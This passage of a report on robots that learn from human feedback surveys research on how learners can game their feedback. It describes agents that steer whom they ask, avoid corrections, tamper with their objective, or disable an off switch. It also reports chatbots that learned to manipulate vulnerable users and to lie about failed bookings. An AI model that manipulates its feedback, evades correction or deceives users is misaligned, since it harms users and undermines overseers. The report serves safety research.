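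In a warehouse, the employer owns the robot, pays the worker who stands beside it and sets the pace for both. A picking robot might learn from both the employer's output figures and workers' pushes. If each item delivered on time raises the robot's weight on speed by 0.001, and each push from a worker who feels crowded lowers it by 0.1, a shift with 1,000 on-time items and five pushes raises the weight by 0.5. The worker may also hold back from pushing because each push takes time and she has a target to meet. A learning method that treats silence as approval, as MILE does, would then treat the pace as acceptable to her. Employers can reasonably decide which orders come first and how fast the robot moves in an empty aisle, but a worker's distance from a moving arm shouldn't depend on output.

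### Preferences and protections

Some conflicts between users are about preferences that people can reasonably trade off, such as which room the robot cleans first, how much it talks, or who it serves first. Others concern protections, which one person's feedback should never remove for someone else. These protections include limiting the robot's speed and force near people, keeping each resident's medicines separate, and letting each person stop the robot or keep it out of their room.

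A weighted sum can't guarantee a protection, because a large enough gain on one term can outweigh a loss on another. With a weight of 5 on distance, the tea robot will take up to 2.5 seconds longer to stay an extra half metre from a face. If furniture makes the wide path three seconds longer than the direct one, the robot passes close. A higher weight would make it accept longer detours, but enough feedback in favour of speed can lower the weight again. Protections therefore belong outside the objective, like the minimum pull in the handover study.

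The limits also need a rule about who can change them. One workable rule is that anyone can make the robot more careful around themselves, but only the person at risk, or someone entitled to act for them, can make it less careful, and only within the range the maker has tested. Anna could then ask for more distance at her chair without putting the cup out of Ben's reach at his. Ben could bring the arm closer to himself but not to Anna. At a shared table, the robot would first exclude every distance that is unsafe for any of them, then use the median to choose among the rest.

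Under this rule, a robot that guarantees each resident control over her own room will sometimes end up with an arrangement that every resident likes less than some alternative. This follows from a theorem Amartya Sen proved in 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no procedure can always follow unanimous preferences and also let each person's wishes prevail within a personal domain, if people might have any preferences at all. The drawback seems worth accepting for a machine that can injure people.

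Protections would also change the results for the balance tests. If an older person has nearly fallen and refuses to try again, her refusal should be final, and the 11.7% of combinations in which the caregiver's arguments prevailed would fall to zero. The case is harder when she wants another try and the caregiver objects. The risk is mainly her own, yet Civit and colleagues' robot did not let her repeat the test in any combination with a risk of falling. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that designers look for ways to preserve a resident's independence while keeping her safe. Here, the robot could offer to repeat the test once someone is beside her to catch her.

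## How a robot can influence the feedback it learns from

A care robot's behaviour affects which corrections it receives, and it learns only from the feedback it gets. If it brings Ben his tea while he is dozing, he won't pull its arm closer, and if it keeps to the far side of a table, nobody can push it.

A robot can accidentally influence the feedback it learns from. The problem gets worse if the robot chooses its actions by how well they will score under the objective it will have later. Engineers usually have a system learn an objective first and pursue it afterwards. A robot that does both at once can raise its score by serving people better or by steering them towards feedback that gives it an objective that is easier to meet.

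### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns it by asking either one and cannot change it. But if the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.

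A learning process is riggable if the robot's policy can change the objective it learns on average. To be unriggable, it has to meet this condition:

Σ P(h | π) · E(R | h) is the same for every policy π

Here h is a complete history of what the robot did and observed, and P(h | π) is the probability of that history under policy π. E(R | h) is the average objective the robot would learn from that history. The sum runs over all histories, and the condition must also hold from any point partway through a history.

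Suppose one nurse would set the tea robot's weight on distance to 2 and another would set it to 5. The average weight is 2.3 if the robot asks the first nurse nine times out of ten, and 4.7 if it asks the second nurse that often. The process is therefore riggable, because the robot can change the average by choosing which nurse to ask.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

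Each μ is one way the world might be, and it determines the probability of each objective R. The robot's history is only evidence about which μ is true.

Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be manipulated. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward for losing instead. Either way, a win for white has a 50% chance of being rewarded, so the average objective is the same and the process is unriggable. But the program does better by reversing the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

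### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small simulated grid. The agent starts one square below some money and one square above a stethoscope. The father is one square to the west and the mother is two squares to the east. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker objective, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor objective. Each step subtracts 0.1 under both.

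The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer fixes its objective. If it asks nobody, it keeps an equal mixture of the two objectives. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one and trained agents by trial and error under four assumptions about the parents' answers.

| Parents' answers | What the agent learns to do | Reward it expects | True reward | Reward with the remedy below |
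|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, but unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent could have gone straight to the money and earned 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. But without the mother's answer on record, it would have counted only half of the money's value and scored this route at 4.9. Visiting the mother and returning to the money takes five steps, so it earns 9.5. The agent learns nothing from the detour because it had already learned what she would say.

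This waste can become much larger. If asking the mother lowered the reward by an extra 1 under both objectives, the agent would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it could get as a doctor. It would accept a loss under every objective it might end up with. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, while any riggable process can lead to one if its objectives are suitably relabelled.

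The second case is more worrying for safety, because the agent avoids a correction it needs. If it asked the father, it would have to pursue the stethoscope and earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it asks nobody, it keeps the mixed objective, under which the money is worth 5. The money is worth nothing under the correct objective, so the agent's true reward is just the penalty for one step.

When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each objective has a 50% chance whichever parent the agent asks. The agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects to earn 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2, compared with 5.0 for asking the mother. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong objective and earns −0.3. Its true average is (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. The process is uninfluenceable only when the parents always agree, and then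 asking the nearer one does no harm.

### A robot that chooses which nurse to ask

Suppose a care robot takes drinks to residents on a ward. It may ask a nurse whether to finish quickly or to wait with each resident until they have had their drink. The robot can more easily score highly on speed than on patience.

A hospital robot whose objective favours speed can influence its feedback by choosing which nurse to ask. If it has learned that a nurse at the far end of the ward favours speed, it will go past a closer nurse to ask him. If it predicts that both would tell it to wait, it will rush the round without asking. If it can't predict their answers, it will ask whoever is nearest, even if the decision belongs to the nurse in charge. Whenever it does ask, its log will show a real question and an honest answer, so an inspector who checks only whether the robot obeyed will find nothing wrong.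 A fair rule for combining the nurses' answers doesn't help if the robot decides whose answers to collect.

The answer a robot would seek is also hard to predict, because it can depend on how an engineer wrote the objective. The tea robot's best path scores −7.4 with a weight of 2 on distance and −6 with a weight of 5. A robot that sought the higher score would therefore ask the nurse who sets the weight to 5, and would then stay away from people's faces.

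Now suppose the engineer had subtracted a penalty for coming closer than one metre, equal to the weight multiplied by the shortfall in metres. The direct path falls short by 0.7 metres and the wide path by 0.2. With a weight of 2, the direct path is best and scores −1.4 − 8 = −9.4. With a weight of 5, the wide path is best and scores −1 − 10 = −11. The robot takes the same path as before at each weight, so testing it with fixed weights would not reveal any difference between the two versions. But because −9.4 is higher than −11, this robot would seek out the nurse who sets the weight to 2, and would then pass close to everyone.

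### Learning from what would have happened

To remove the incentive, Armstrong and colleagues propose giving the robot the objective it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. They illustrate this with an agent that has to maximise a reward written on a note in an envelope. If someone wrote the note an hour ago, the agent has nothing to manipulate. If someone will write it in an hour's time, the agent can write its own instead. If the agent has to maximise whatever someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, tampering is useless, because the agent's own note contains no information about what that person would have written.

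In the grid, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother. The last column of the table shows the rewards for agents trained this way. On the ward, the default could be to ask the nurse in charge at the start of the shift. The robot could still talk to other nurses, but only to help it predict her answer.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out limits of this remedy. The robot must learn how people give feedback, and people must respond the same way in the imagined case as in the real one. The calculation can require a lot of computation. The robot still has a reason to seek information, and it may do so in unacceptable ways, such as interrogating someone forcefully. A care robot, for example, might wake residents to ask how they like their tea.

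Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A care home, however, will want to change who is in charge, add a feature after a complaint or reset a resident's profile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

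A care home could get part of the benefit by using a staff rota to set whom the robot asks for feedback and when. The robot could not then choose a convenient nurse, but it could still affect who was close enough to give feedback by pushing it.

### Which robots have a reason to influence feedback

Whether a robot exploits a riggable process depends on how it plans. The Berkeley arm that learns from pushes plans each path as if nobody will touch it, so it never chooses a path to attract or prevent pushes. In the full model, which Losey and colleagues simplified for speed, the robot would anticipate people's actions and be penalized for human effort. A faster computer that could solve the full model could therefore give the robot an incentive to reduce that penalty, which the current version lacks. The robot might do so by behaving well or by staying where people find it hard to push.

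Everitt and colleagues compare several agent designs in a grid. The agent should collect diamonds, but its initial objective rewards rocks. The user corrects the objective if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares.

- An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive changes the objective so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects both.
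- An agent that judges the future by its present objective, and takes into account that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its present objective, but plans as if that objective will never change, does not avoid the user. It ends up collecting diamonds.

The Berkeley arm is most like the diamond-collecting agent, which has no reason to interfere with its objective as long as the objective affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption could fail in a care home if residents treated the robot differently once they knew its objective. The agent also has no reason to protect its objective from a teenager's joke. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether protecting the objective from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

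A robot that plans only for the short term has no incentive to influence its feedback, but its actions can still do so. If it happens to serve Ben while he is asleep, for example, it will learn mostly from Anna.

Training over many interactions can give a robot a much stronger incentive to influence its feedback. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a real robot arm with a reward of −1 for the action just before a person took over and 0 for every other action. The arm learned to choose actions that would lead to fewer future takeovers. After about 20 minutes, it could fit a peg into a tight hole every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

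Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to step in when the robot is doing badly. In a simulated task where a robot hand turned a pen, the method scored an average of 78 when takeovers followed this pattern and 35 when they came at random. The reward is the same whether the robot makes no mistake or makes one the person can't see. A robot could therefore avoid the penalty by working out of the person's sight, or by moving too quickly for them to react. The arm's success with the peg is good evidence that it learned the task, because the peg was either in the hole or not. In a home there may be no such check on whether the robot handled a resident gently.

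*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes using a second learning program to decide when to take over from the robot and when to return control. People can still take over if the program fails to. This leaves less human feedback for the robot to influence, but the robot's safety depends more on what the second program has learned to detect.

### Stop commands as feedback

When someone stops a robot, they also give it evidence that its plan was bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies whether a robot that aims to do what a person wants would let that person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

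Suppose a robot is about to hand a resident a cup of tea. It estimates a 75% chance that doing so is worth 4 to her and a 25% chance that it is worth −6 because the tea is too hot. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 on average. The robot does better by waiting for her decision, because if she switches it off only when the tea is too hot, the average rises to 0.75 × 4 = 3.

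This advantage shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 3 − 4.5e. Once she is wrong more than a third of the time, ignoring her has a higher expected value than waiting. If the robot assigned probability 1 to the handover being worth 4, even a slight chance of a mistaken stop would make waiting worse than acting.

The robot therefore has a reason to wait for the person's decision only if it is uncertain about what the person wants and the person is reasonably good at deciding. The Berkeley arm, with its single best guess of the weights, would have no such reason. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is less certain than its evidence warrants, especially if it has many options.

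A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a large off switch. In a care home, the same reasoning could lead a robot to ignore a stop command from a resident with dementia.

The game also assumes that the robot makes a single decision, that a person can stop it without any loss, and that the robot can learn about her wishes only from whether she uses the switch. A care robot meets the same people every day, can learn about them in other ways and loses time whenever someone stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

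A robot can also have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person if it has information that she lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that deletes files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

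| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The best plan for both of them therefore has the assistant sometimes acting without asking her.

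Garber and colleagues proved that giving a person more information, short of everything an AI assistant has, can sometimes make the assistant defer to the person less. If either could share all their information with the other, the better-informed one could make the decision. But a care robot might detect that a cup is unusually heavy, while the nurse knows that the resident has trouble swallowing. Showing the nurse some of the robot's data would not necessarily make the robot more likely to wait for her decision.

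Relying on a robot's objective to keep its stop button working is therefore risky. A stop circuit that the learning software can't control is more dependable, but if each stop lowers the robot's score, the robot could still learn to avoid people who press the button.

### When the robot changes what people want

As well as affecting what it learns about users' preferences, a robot can change the preferences themselves. Suppose a resident likes to make her own tea, but the robot always brings it before she gets up. After some months, she walks less and comes to prefer being served. Her positive feedback is then sincere, but she might have objected if someone had described this outcome to her at the start.

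*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases by letting the way a person scores behaviour change in response to what the system does. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially scores this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards, so the system gains by having changed him.

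Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases in which a person's preferences can change irreversibly. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others. A recommender system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait because people click on it now, even though it makes them trust later recommendations less. A system that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account. Similarly, a robot that plans only a short way ahead could learn to do everything for a resident because she is pleased each time, without taking into account that she is losing the ability to do things herself.

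Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences should count. The table shows how each applies to the example of the resident and her tea.

| What the robot's behaviour is judged by | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | Rewards the robot for making her easier to please |
| Her preferences at the end | Ignores what she wanted before the robot influenced her |
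| Her preferences at the start | Can prevent her from changing her mind |
| The preferences she would have developed without the robot | Rules out better ones and can still allow harmful influence |
| Her preferences at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the robot doing almost nothing |
| Her immediate reaction to each action | Misses slow harm and can still reward influence |
| One set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Requires a value judgement and can still lead to influence away from it |
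| Every set of preferences she might have, none of which may be worse off than without the robot | May permit only inaction |

None of the eight works well in every case. Forbidding all influence would also rule out useful help, such as encouraging a resident to walk after an operation. Asking her again every few months wouldn't solve the problem, because by then she might sincerely prefer the habits the robot had encouraged. A better safeguard would be to record, before the robot arrives, what she wants to keep doing for herself, and to have someone other than the robot discuss any change with her.

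### Evidence from chatbots and robots

The clearest of these experiments on manipulating feedback involved chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in most of the settings. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users approved of such advice. In another setting, it told users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

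The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice only to them. In a care home with 100 residents, that would be two people. A robot that behaved badly only with the residents least likely to object could pass a test that didn't include them.

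The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from travelling instead. After the harmful training, models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

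These 2024 results come from older models with up to 27 billion parameters. The simulated users may have been easier to manipulate than real ones, although Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which similar training led models to mislead human evaluators. Longer conversations of up to ten steps did not greatly increase harmful behaviour, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

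None of these experiments shows a physical robot manipulating its users. Armstrong's agents moved around a grid, and Williams's models exchanged text with simulated people. The arm trained by Luo and colleagues had an incentive to avoid corrections and learned its tasks, but the results don't show that it influenced the person supervising it. Deliberate steering of feedback by physical robots is therefore a prediction based on how they learn.

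A single robot might also have too little experience to discover such a strategy. Williams and colleagues prepared 76,800 opening situations for the therapy conversations alone. A robot that served 100 drinks a day would need more than two years to reach that many encounters, but a fleet of 1,000 would reach it within a day. A manufacturer that trains a shared model on its customers' reactions therefore has more reason to test for manipulation than one whose robots each learn alone.

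## Preventing harm while the robot tries out new behaviour

A robot that learns from feedback has to do things it has never done before, because no correction could improve it if it repeated only movements that people had already approved. When the cup robot learned to penalise higher paths, it carried the cup lower than the person had pushed it, along a route nobody had demonstrated. To find out which of two handovers someone prefers, a robot has to perform both.

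New behaviour is riskiest just after the objective changes, because feedback from one place is a poor guide to how the robot should behave in another. Suppose the tea robot learned to give distance a weight of 5 from pushes at a single armchair, where its paths passed 0.3 to 0.8 metres from a face. Those pushes fit an objective in which every extra metre adds 5 points, but they fit equally well one in which distance beyond 1 metre adds nothing.

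Now the robot crosses a large lounge. It can pass 1 metre from the residents in 10 seconds, or 3 metres from them in 16 seconds by going along the top of a staircase. Each path earns 5 points per metre of distance and loses 1 point per second. If every metre counts, the short path scores 5 − 10 = −5 and the staircase path scores 15 − 16 = −1, so the robot takes the staircase path. If distance beyond 1 metre earns nothing, the short path still scores −5 but the staircase path scores 5 − 16 = −11, so the robot takes the short path. No push at the armchair could have shown which of these two objectives was right.

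Planning makes the problem worse. A planner compares many paths and picks the one with the highest score, so it tends to pick paths whose scores are mistakenly high. These errors are most likely where the robot has had no feedback.

### Caution, questions and supervision

Constrained learning gives the robot penalty points for unsafe behaviour, such as one point each time its arm passes within 0.5 metres of a face. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average score on the objective among those whose average penalty stays under a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a robot can meet it and still treat one person badly. If the limit is one close pass per 100 trips, a robot that makes 100 trips a day may pass close to the same resident every day because her chair is in a narrow corner. The method also covers only the behaviour that engineers specified as unsafe. Tsai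 and colleagues add that the evidence for it is specific to the objective and conditions used in training, and a robot that revises its objective will soon be operating outside them.

A robot can also allow for its uncertainty when it plans. Mehta and Losey's robot averages the scores of three networks. Suppose the networks score a familiar path at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and an untried one at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The untried path has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.57, but a more cautious planner would compare the lowest scores and choose the familiar path. This helps only if the networks' scores differ where they are wrong. All three learned from the same feedback, so if nobody ever corrected the robot near a staircase, all three may score the staircase route too high.

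If the robot can't tell which action is safe, it can look again or ask. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord may be caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm could stay well clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table by the cord. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues want it to look from another angle, ask the user or leave the lamp where it is. This protects the pitcher only if the robot recognises that the cord might be a hazard. Google DeepMind has begun to test for this ability. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a benchmark that checks whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

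With human takeover, a supervisor takes control when they judge that the robot has gone wrong. The arm that Luo and colleagues trained this way learned its tasks well, but its success rates measure how often it finished them, not how often it avoided accidents. The supervisor may also react too late. The shortest typical delay that Pang and colleagues measured was two seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres, and one moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 20 centimetres. Takeover is therefore a reasonable safeguard for slow work, but not for a fast arm near someone's face.

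A robot can't hurt anyone while it practises in simulation, which is why FLEX's developers showed participants a simulated arm. But what it learns there carries over only if the simulator models the hazard and the real robot can sense it. Tsai and colleagues give the example of OmniGibson, a household simulator that tracks the temperature of objects. In the 2026 competition that uses it, robots receive only colour images, depth and the positions of their own joints, so a dangerously hot glass can look just like a cold one.

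### A speed limit that depends on distance

None of these methods puts a limit on every single movement. A safety filter does, by checking each commanded motion and altering or blocking it if it would break a fixed safety condition. Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a number, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter enforces the condition

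ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is how fast the margin h is changing and α is a rate that engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot may use it up.

Suppose engineers want to keep the tea robot's arm at least 0.5 metres from people. The margin is the distance minus 0.5 metres. With a rate of 1 per second, the condition becomes

approach speed ≤ distance − 0.5

with the speed in metres per second and the distance in metres. The last column of the table shows what happens when the planner asks for 0.8 metres per second straight towards someone.

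| Distance (m) | Margin (m) | Highest approach speed (m/s) | Speed after filtering (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An arm that always approached as fast as the filter allowed would keep slowing down. Starting 1.5 metres away, it would be at 0.87 metres after one second, 0.64 after two and 0.55 after three, and it would never reach 0.5 metres.

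The condition does not depend on the learned objective. If false labels had pushed the weight on distance down to −0.4, as in the earlier example, the planner could still command an approach at 0.8 metres per second from 0.7 metres away, but the filter would limit the arm to 0.2 metres per second, as it would if the weight were −40. The filter picks the permitted motion closest to the planner's command, so it removes only the excess approach speed and leaves sideways movement unchanged. It also protects people before anyone has reviewed what the robot learned. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) places the approval of lasting changes in a separate loop, much slower than the one that moves the robot.

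The guarantee depends on several assumptions, all of which can fail in a home. One is that the filter receives accurate positions for people. If the camera misses a woman under a blanket, the filter has no distance to her and lets the arm move at the full 0.8 metres per second. If the camera places her 0.2 metres too far away, the arm can come within 0.3 metres of her.

The robot must also be able to do what the condition requires. If she leans towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.7 metres away, the margin shrinks too fast even if the arm stays still. The arm then has to back away at 0.3 metres per second, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it.

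The checks also have to be frequent. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) proved in *CBF-RL* that a condition designed for smooth motion still works when a computer acts in steps, with an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter. They recommend steps of about a hundredth of a second or less. A filter that checked only every two seconds would allow a speed of 1.0 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, and the arm would travel 2 metres before the next check.

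Even a perfect filter of this kind misses hazards that don't depend on how close the robot is to a person. Suppose the robot puts a hot drink on a low table beside a toddler and backs away, and the toddler reaches for the cup. The filter does not intervene, because the robot's arm never comes within 0.6 metres of the child.

Sometimes the filter's intervention causes harm. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was only 5.3 degrees. For an arm that slows steadily from 1 metre per second, the gentler stop would need another 7 centimetres. The filter therefore needs information about what the robot is carrying, because a robot has to begin braking earlier with hot tea than with a towel.

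### Training with a filter

An ordinary safety filter corrects a robot's unsafe moves, but the robot doesn't learn from the corrections. Yang and colleagues tested whether it could. They trained policies to cross a simulated area with obstacles, using the filter to correct unsafe moves, a penalty whenever the filter had to step in, or both. They then tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
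|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

As the 38.7% result shows, adding a filter to a learning robot does not necessarily teach it to avoid unsafe moves. Because the filter always corrected the policy's moves, training did not discourage unsafe ones. When the researchers removed the filter, the policy did worse than one with no safety training. The penalty prevented most of this drop in performance.

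Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, and ran it in the real world with no filter. When commanded to walk into obstacles, it changed speed and avoided them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, on which a robot trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. These were demonstrations, and the researchers give no success rate for the physical robot.

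They left the filter out because errors in a real robot's estimate of its own position make a filter hard to run. That may be sensible for a humanoid whose policy stays fixed, but it's a poor choice for a robot whose objective keeps changing, because retraining on a new objective could remove the caution the policy had learned. Even before any such change, the best policy in simulation failed on about 7% of layouts without its filter and on 1% with it.

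### Robots that explore on their own

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent account of physical robots exploring. The researchers gave control of real robots to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs its own programs. The agent received written instructions but no demonstrations. It tried a task, examined the result and rewrote its program until it worked. The robots therefore tried movements that nobody had checked, which is also a problem in online reward learning. The method differed from online reward learning because the agent's underlying model and goals stayed the same.

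The researchers kept the safeguards in software that the agent could not modify. The robots moved only while an operator had them enabled, and the operator could stop them immediately. The software checked that each command stayed within the workspace and joint limits and would not make the robot hit itself. It rejected any command that broke a limit and reported which limit to the agent, so that the agent could try something else.

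The robots still had accidents. A two-armed wheeled robot turned on the spot and swung the back of its base into a cabinet. It also overloaded a wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting. On a different robot, the arm's elbow hit a camera. The agent drew a rule from each accident. Before every move, it now checked the area the base would sweep, and it kept the arm away from the cameras. Later it declined to pick up a banana because its forearm would have passed about a centimetre from a camera, and it asked the operator to move the banana instead.

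These rules are worth learning, but each one came after an accident. The checks did not cover the cabinet or the camera, so they could not prevent the first collision. In a home, the first collision might be the robot's base swinging into a person's legs.

People also had to help often, as the table shows.

| Task | What ran without intervention | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in an air fryer | 4 of 9 program runs | Reset the scene between runs |
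| Find a cube under shuffled cups | 3 trials in a row, out of 12 | Reset the scene, helped by hand in one trial |
| Wipe up a stain | The last 2 of 13 attempts | Washed the towel and added soap |
| Rebuild a wooden tower | The final attempt | Reset pieces, restarted the gripper |
| Fit metal pegs into holes | Nothing | Taped down the board, pulled out stuck pegs |
| Tidy a room | Nothing, in three trials | Gave advice, re-enabled the robot after faults |

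The robots became more independent with practice. But the tidying robot, whose work was most like a household robot's, completed all its subtasks in every trial only when an operator was involved throughout. Much of the help was unrelated to safety. A company that sold such a robot would have to provide someone to give this help, or limit exploration to tasks where a failed attempt does no damage.

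### Hazards that depend on the scene

A filter can enforce a rule about hot drinks and toddlers only if something first recognises the drink and the toddler. Researchers have begun to connect filters to models that interpret what the robot sees. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a system restricted a robot arm differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. The system also blocked the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

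These systems fail mainly at interpretation. CORE, another system in their review, works out rules from camera images and keeps a robot out of the areas where they apply. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE enforced the correct boundaries, and its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting a boundary in the wrong place.

Some hazards can't be seen. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth, is interrupted while rinsing it, and later has to wipe a pale chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't tell by looking whether any paint is left. It needs to record that the cloth was dirty and keep that record until a check shows the cloth is clean. A household robot that has handled raw chicken or spilled medicine would need the same kind of record.

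Google DeepMind has tried writing safety rules into a robot constitution, a plain-language list that a model consults when it judges whether an action is acceptable. A person can read and change these rules, which is a great advantage over a neural network. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes how to generate a constitution automatically from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. It also introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, which covers 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. With the best generated constitution, a model agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with a constitution written by people or with none, but it still disagreed in about one case in six.

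The second version of the benchmark tests whether models notice danger in time. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) bases its scenarios on American emergency-room records, such as the case of a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse with video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Smaller and faster models, which are easier to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones.

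Jindal and colleagues also gave models a list of a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke a limit. Models given extra training on such problems did better than all the leading ones. Much stronger models have replaced those in the study, so its exact figures are out of date.

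Newer models will still carry out dangerous orders. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a September test in which three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled real robot arms. The systems explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials of five deliberately hazardous tasks, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Although the figures don't show how many of the other attempts would have hurt someone, they show that a model's own judgement is a weak safeguard against dangerous instructions.

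*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that stops a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume when the way is clear. But Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab recommends several layers of protection in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, so that one mistake is less likely to defeat them all. These layers include explicit rules for the model, checks at several stages between a request and a movement, and training data about safety.

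In a robot that learns from its users, a model that interprets the scene can add restrictions, such as keeping hot drinks out of a child's reach. It should not be able to remove the basic limits on speed and distance, because a single misreading of the scene could then cancel both.

### Contact with people

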